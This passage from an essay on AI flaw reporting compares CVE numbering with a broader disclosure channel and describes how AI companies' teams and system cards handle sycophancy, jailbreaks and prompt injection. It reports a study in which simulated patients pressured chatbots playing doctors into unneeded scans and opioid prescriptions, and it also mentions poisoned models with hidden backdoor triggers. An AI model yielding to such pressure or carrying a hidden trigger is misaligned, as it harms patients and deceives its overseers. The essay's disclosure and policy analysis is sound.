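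NVIDIA also argues that a number is useful only if the issue is specific to one model, because a weakness that all models share does not need a separate entry for each. This depends on how much models differ, and Promptfoo's *Clinical LLM Sycophancy*, an entry in a public database of language model weaknesses, shows that they can differ a great deal. It summarises a study in which simulated patients pressed 19 models for unnecessary care. The models played emergency doctors, and their system prompts told them to follow medical guidelines. In one example, a patient with an ordinary migraine says that a cousin died of a brain tumour, and the model agrees to order a CT scan.

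Overall, patients obtained unnecessary CT scans in 38.8% of attempts and opioid prescriptions in 25.0%. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time and Llama 4 Maverick 88% of the time, while models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 20% to 50% of the time. A hospital choosing a model would want to know this, but a table of test scores would be more useful to it than 19 separate CVE numbers, particularly since a score can show improvement in the next version.

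Promptfoo calls the behaviour a "critical vulnerability", although it gives no severity rating and notes that its identifier is not an official CVE number. The word "vulnerability" is easier to defend here than in the pharmacist's case, because the simulated patients are trying to overcome a rule in the system prompt, and the CVE definition covers behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy. If the model could really issue prescriptions, a person seeking opioids would have a clear reason to attack it. NVIDIA would presumably reply that the hospital's software should require a doctor's approval, which is the right fix for prescriptions.

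Promptfoo's proposed remedies suggest that the failure is a disposition. It recommends testing models in long conversations with persistent users, penalising agreement with harmful premises during training, rewarding well-reasoned refusals, putting clinical ethics into the model's constitution, and simulating pressure from colleagues before deployment. A hospital could not install any of these as a patch. The entry also covers one weakness in many products, so it is closer to a CWE listing, which describes a kind of weakness, than to a CVE record.

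NVIDIA allows one exception, for a backdoor that an attacker plants in a particular model by poisoning its training data. A CVE number may be justified in that case because the altered weights are a discrete object that people can identify and replace. Under its 2023 criteria, Google also accepted reports of backdoors in its own models if the output could change a victim's account or data. The backdoored models that Su and colleagues trained show why this exception makes sense, since they behaved well until someone supplied the trigger.

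The exception also weakens the claim that traits cannot be tracked like bugs. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was also a specific version of a model, and its fault largely went away when OpenAI restored the previous version. If that version had been given an identifying number, people would have known exactly what to avoid. It still fails NVIDIA's other test, because flattery violates no security property. The two cases differ in the kind of harm and in whether someone planted the behaviour.

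NVIDIA is mostly right about CVE numbers. They help people who must install an update, and customers of a hosted chatbot have no update to install. But that doesn't mean reports like the pharmacist's can go without a number, a public record or a deadline.

### One channel for all flaws

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a broader system in *Position*. The 34 researchers and practitioners, who come from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, consider the reporting of AI flaws far less developed than the reporting of software vulnerabilities. They want developers to accept reports of a wide range of flaws through disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties. Reporters would use a standard form and follow agreed rules, and developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who did both. Shared infrastructure would then pass each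 report to everyone the flaw might affect.

The pharmacist would not have to decide whether she had found a vulnerability, a content issue or an alignment problem before anyone looked at her evidence, because "flaw", as Cattell and colleagues define it, covers all three. If three chatbots made the same mistake, she could send one report instead of learning three sets of rules. A company that had built a health app on one of the models could also receive a copy. At present, the model's developer might improve the next version while the app kept using the old one.

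Legal protection matters to people who report model failures. Anthropic promises not to sue people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under its bounty policy, but that policy excludes model behaviour. A lawyer might reasonably tell the pharmacist that the promise may not cover her.

The main objection is that a channel open to everything will fill with complaints about tone, politics and wrong answers, and staff will miss the reports that matter. The objection has some force. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said at the CVE forum that large numbers of reports make it hard even to identify which product or engineering team a finding belongs to. A standard form would help if it asked how often the failure occurred, who was harmed and whether anyone had tried to cause it. Staff could then sort reports by the answers instead of relying on reporters to choose the right queue.

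Companies could also accept reports without paying for them. Much of the case for narrow scope concerns money, since a company that pays for every bad reply will keep receiving reports of them. Longpre and colleagues' proposal borrows from bug bounties, but the pharmacist would benefit a good deal from a channel that only acknowledged her report, gave it a number and told her what happened.

But a shared channel would need different secrecy rules for different flaws. Security researchers usually keep a vulnerability confidential until the company has fixed it, so that attackers don't learn of it first. Anthropic asks reporters to wait for its written confirmation before they publish. OpenAI's 2023 bounty forbade researchers to disclose what they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, who later defended Fable 5, told TechTarget at the time that the public should hear about risks a company decides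 not to fix. Her argument is even stronger for flattery, because revealing that a chatbot praises people who stop their medication helps no one do harm and lets patients protect themselves.

NVIDIA's proposal and that of Longpre and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. A company could receive every report in one place, give CVE numbers only to those that meet the security definition, and track the rest in a different system. OpenAI transfers reports between its two bounty programmes, which is a small step in that direction, but both programmes exclude most model behaviour.

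### The teams inside the companies

A report is useful only if it reaches people who can fix the problem. The engineers who maintain the affected software can usually fix an ordinary security flaw, but a model's tendency to flatter users is a problem for the people who choose its training examples and rewards, and they may never see a bug report.

OpenAI had a dedicated team for this kind of fault. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the company was moving its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who had shaped ChatGPT's personality and worked to reduce sycophancy, into its larger post-training group. If sycophancy is a disposition that comes from training, the move makes sense, because the people who notice it would work beside the people who can train it away. The disadvantage is that the group that sets the rewards would also have a large say in whether the result was acceptable.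 OpenAI had made a similar mistake that April, when it judged an update partly by the kind of ratings it had used in training.

A separate group, Safety Systems, then handled safety work. Johannes Heidecke, who led it from 2024, was responsible for alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests of dangerous capabilities, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. He thus oversaw work on both the model's character and its possible misuse. Heidecke left in July 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems.

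Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Both effects are likely. Someone who is involved early can change a reward signal before it does damage, which is the best time to prevent sycophancy. But OpenAI's promise to block launches over such behaviour will be tested when the model is ready and the usage numbers look good. Anyone who objects at that point needs a manager who is not also responsible for delivering the model.

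The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the team's work among existing teams. But in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Under either account, those leaders cover types of catastrophe, and the pharmacist's finding would not naturally fall under any of them.

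Less is known about the other two companies. Google has said that its AI safety teams use product feedback, and that a single panel decides rewards for security and abuse reports. The panel pays the higher of the amounts given by the two reward tables, so a reporter no longer loses money if Google classifies an abuse problem as a security problem or the reverse. Both tables still exclude reports about model behaviour. Anthropic recently hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure and security community, according to SecurityWeek. Her title suggests that she is responsible for security reports, but Anthropic's bounty policy does not identify the team that reads emails about model safety.

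None of the three companies has published how many reports of model behaviour it receives, how often one team passes them to another, or how many have led to retraining. OpenAI also has not made public who makes the final decision when a sycophancy test looks bad but users seem happy. Outsiders can therefore compare the companies' rules but cannot tell which company is best at fixing what people report.

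### How system cards divide the tests

System cards give some indication of how companies organise this work, since each chapter groups tests that the company regards as related. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 covers jailbreaks and prompt injection in a chapter on robustness, and gives health, hallucinations and alignment a chapter each. The alignment chapter includes forecasts of misbehaviour in ordinary use, based on simulated ChatGPT traffic.

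The remedies differ in a similar way. In its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, much like checking that old patches still work, and then attacked it with new automated methods. It credits the improvement in alignment to changes throughout training, from the pre-training data to the grading of replies in reinforcement learning, which is closer to changing the model's character. The two kinds of remedy overlap, because OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when an account has been flagged as high-risk, a safeguard against attackers that works through the model's own behaviour.

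Anthropic has treated sycophancy as part of alignment since at least Claude Opus 4.5. That model's card lists tests of safeguards, honesty and agentic safety, followed by an alignment assessment that includes sycophancy and the ability to sabotage work. The categories can overlap, however. In the alignment assessment in the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports large improvements in hallucination and sycophancy, better resistance to misuse, and slightly worse resistance to harmful system prompts. The last two results measure how the model responds to people who want it to do harm, so they reflect both its character and its resistance to attack.

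This overlap is reasonable, but it makes the cards harder to compare. A reader who wants to know whether Sonnet 5 is easy to attack has to read both the safeguard tests and the alignment assessment, and can't assume that another company's similarly named chapters cover the same things.

Incidents can also change a company's general assessment of its models. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents. Reports therefore matter even when the individual failures have no fix, because enough of them can show that a developer has misjudged how its models tend to behave.

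The pharmacist's finding has no obvious place in these cards. It would probably belong with sycophancy in Anthropic's alignment assessment, and could belong under health, hallucinations or alignment at OpenAI. OpenAI has a related test that uses simulated users to examine how the model handles conversations about mental health. In July the test was in the health chapter of the GPT-5.6 card, but in August OpenAI listed it under safety, beside tests for disallowed content. OpenAI calls the simulated users "adversarial" in the test's title, but in neither document did it put the test in the robustness chapter with the jailbreaks.
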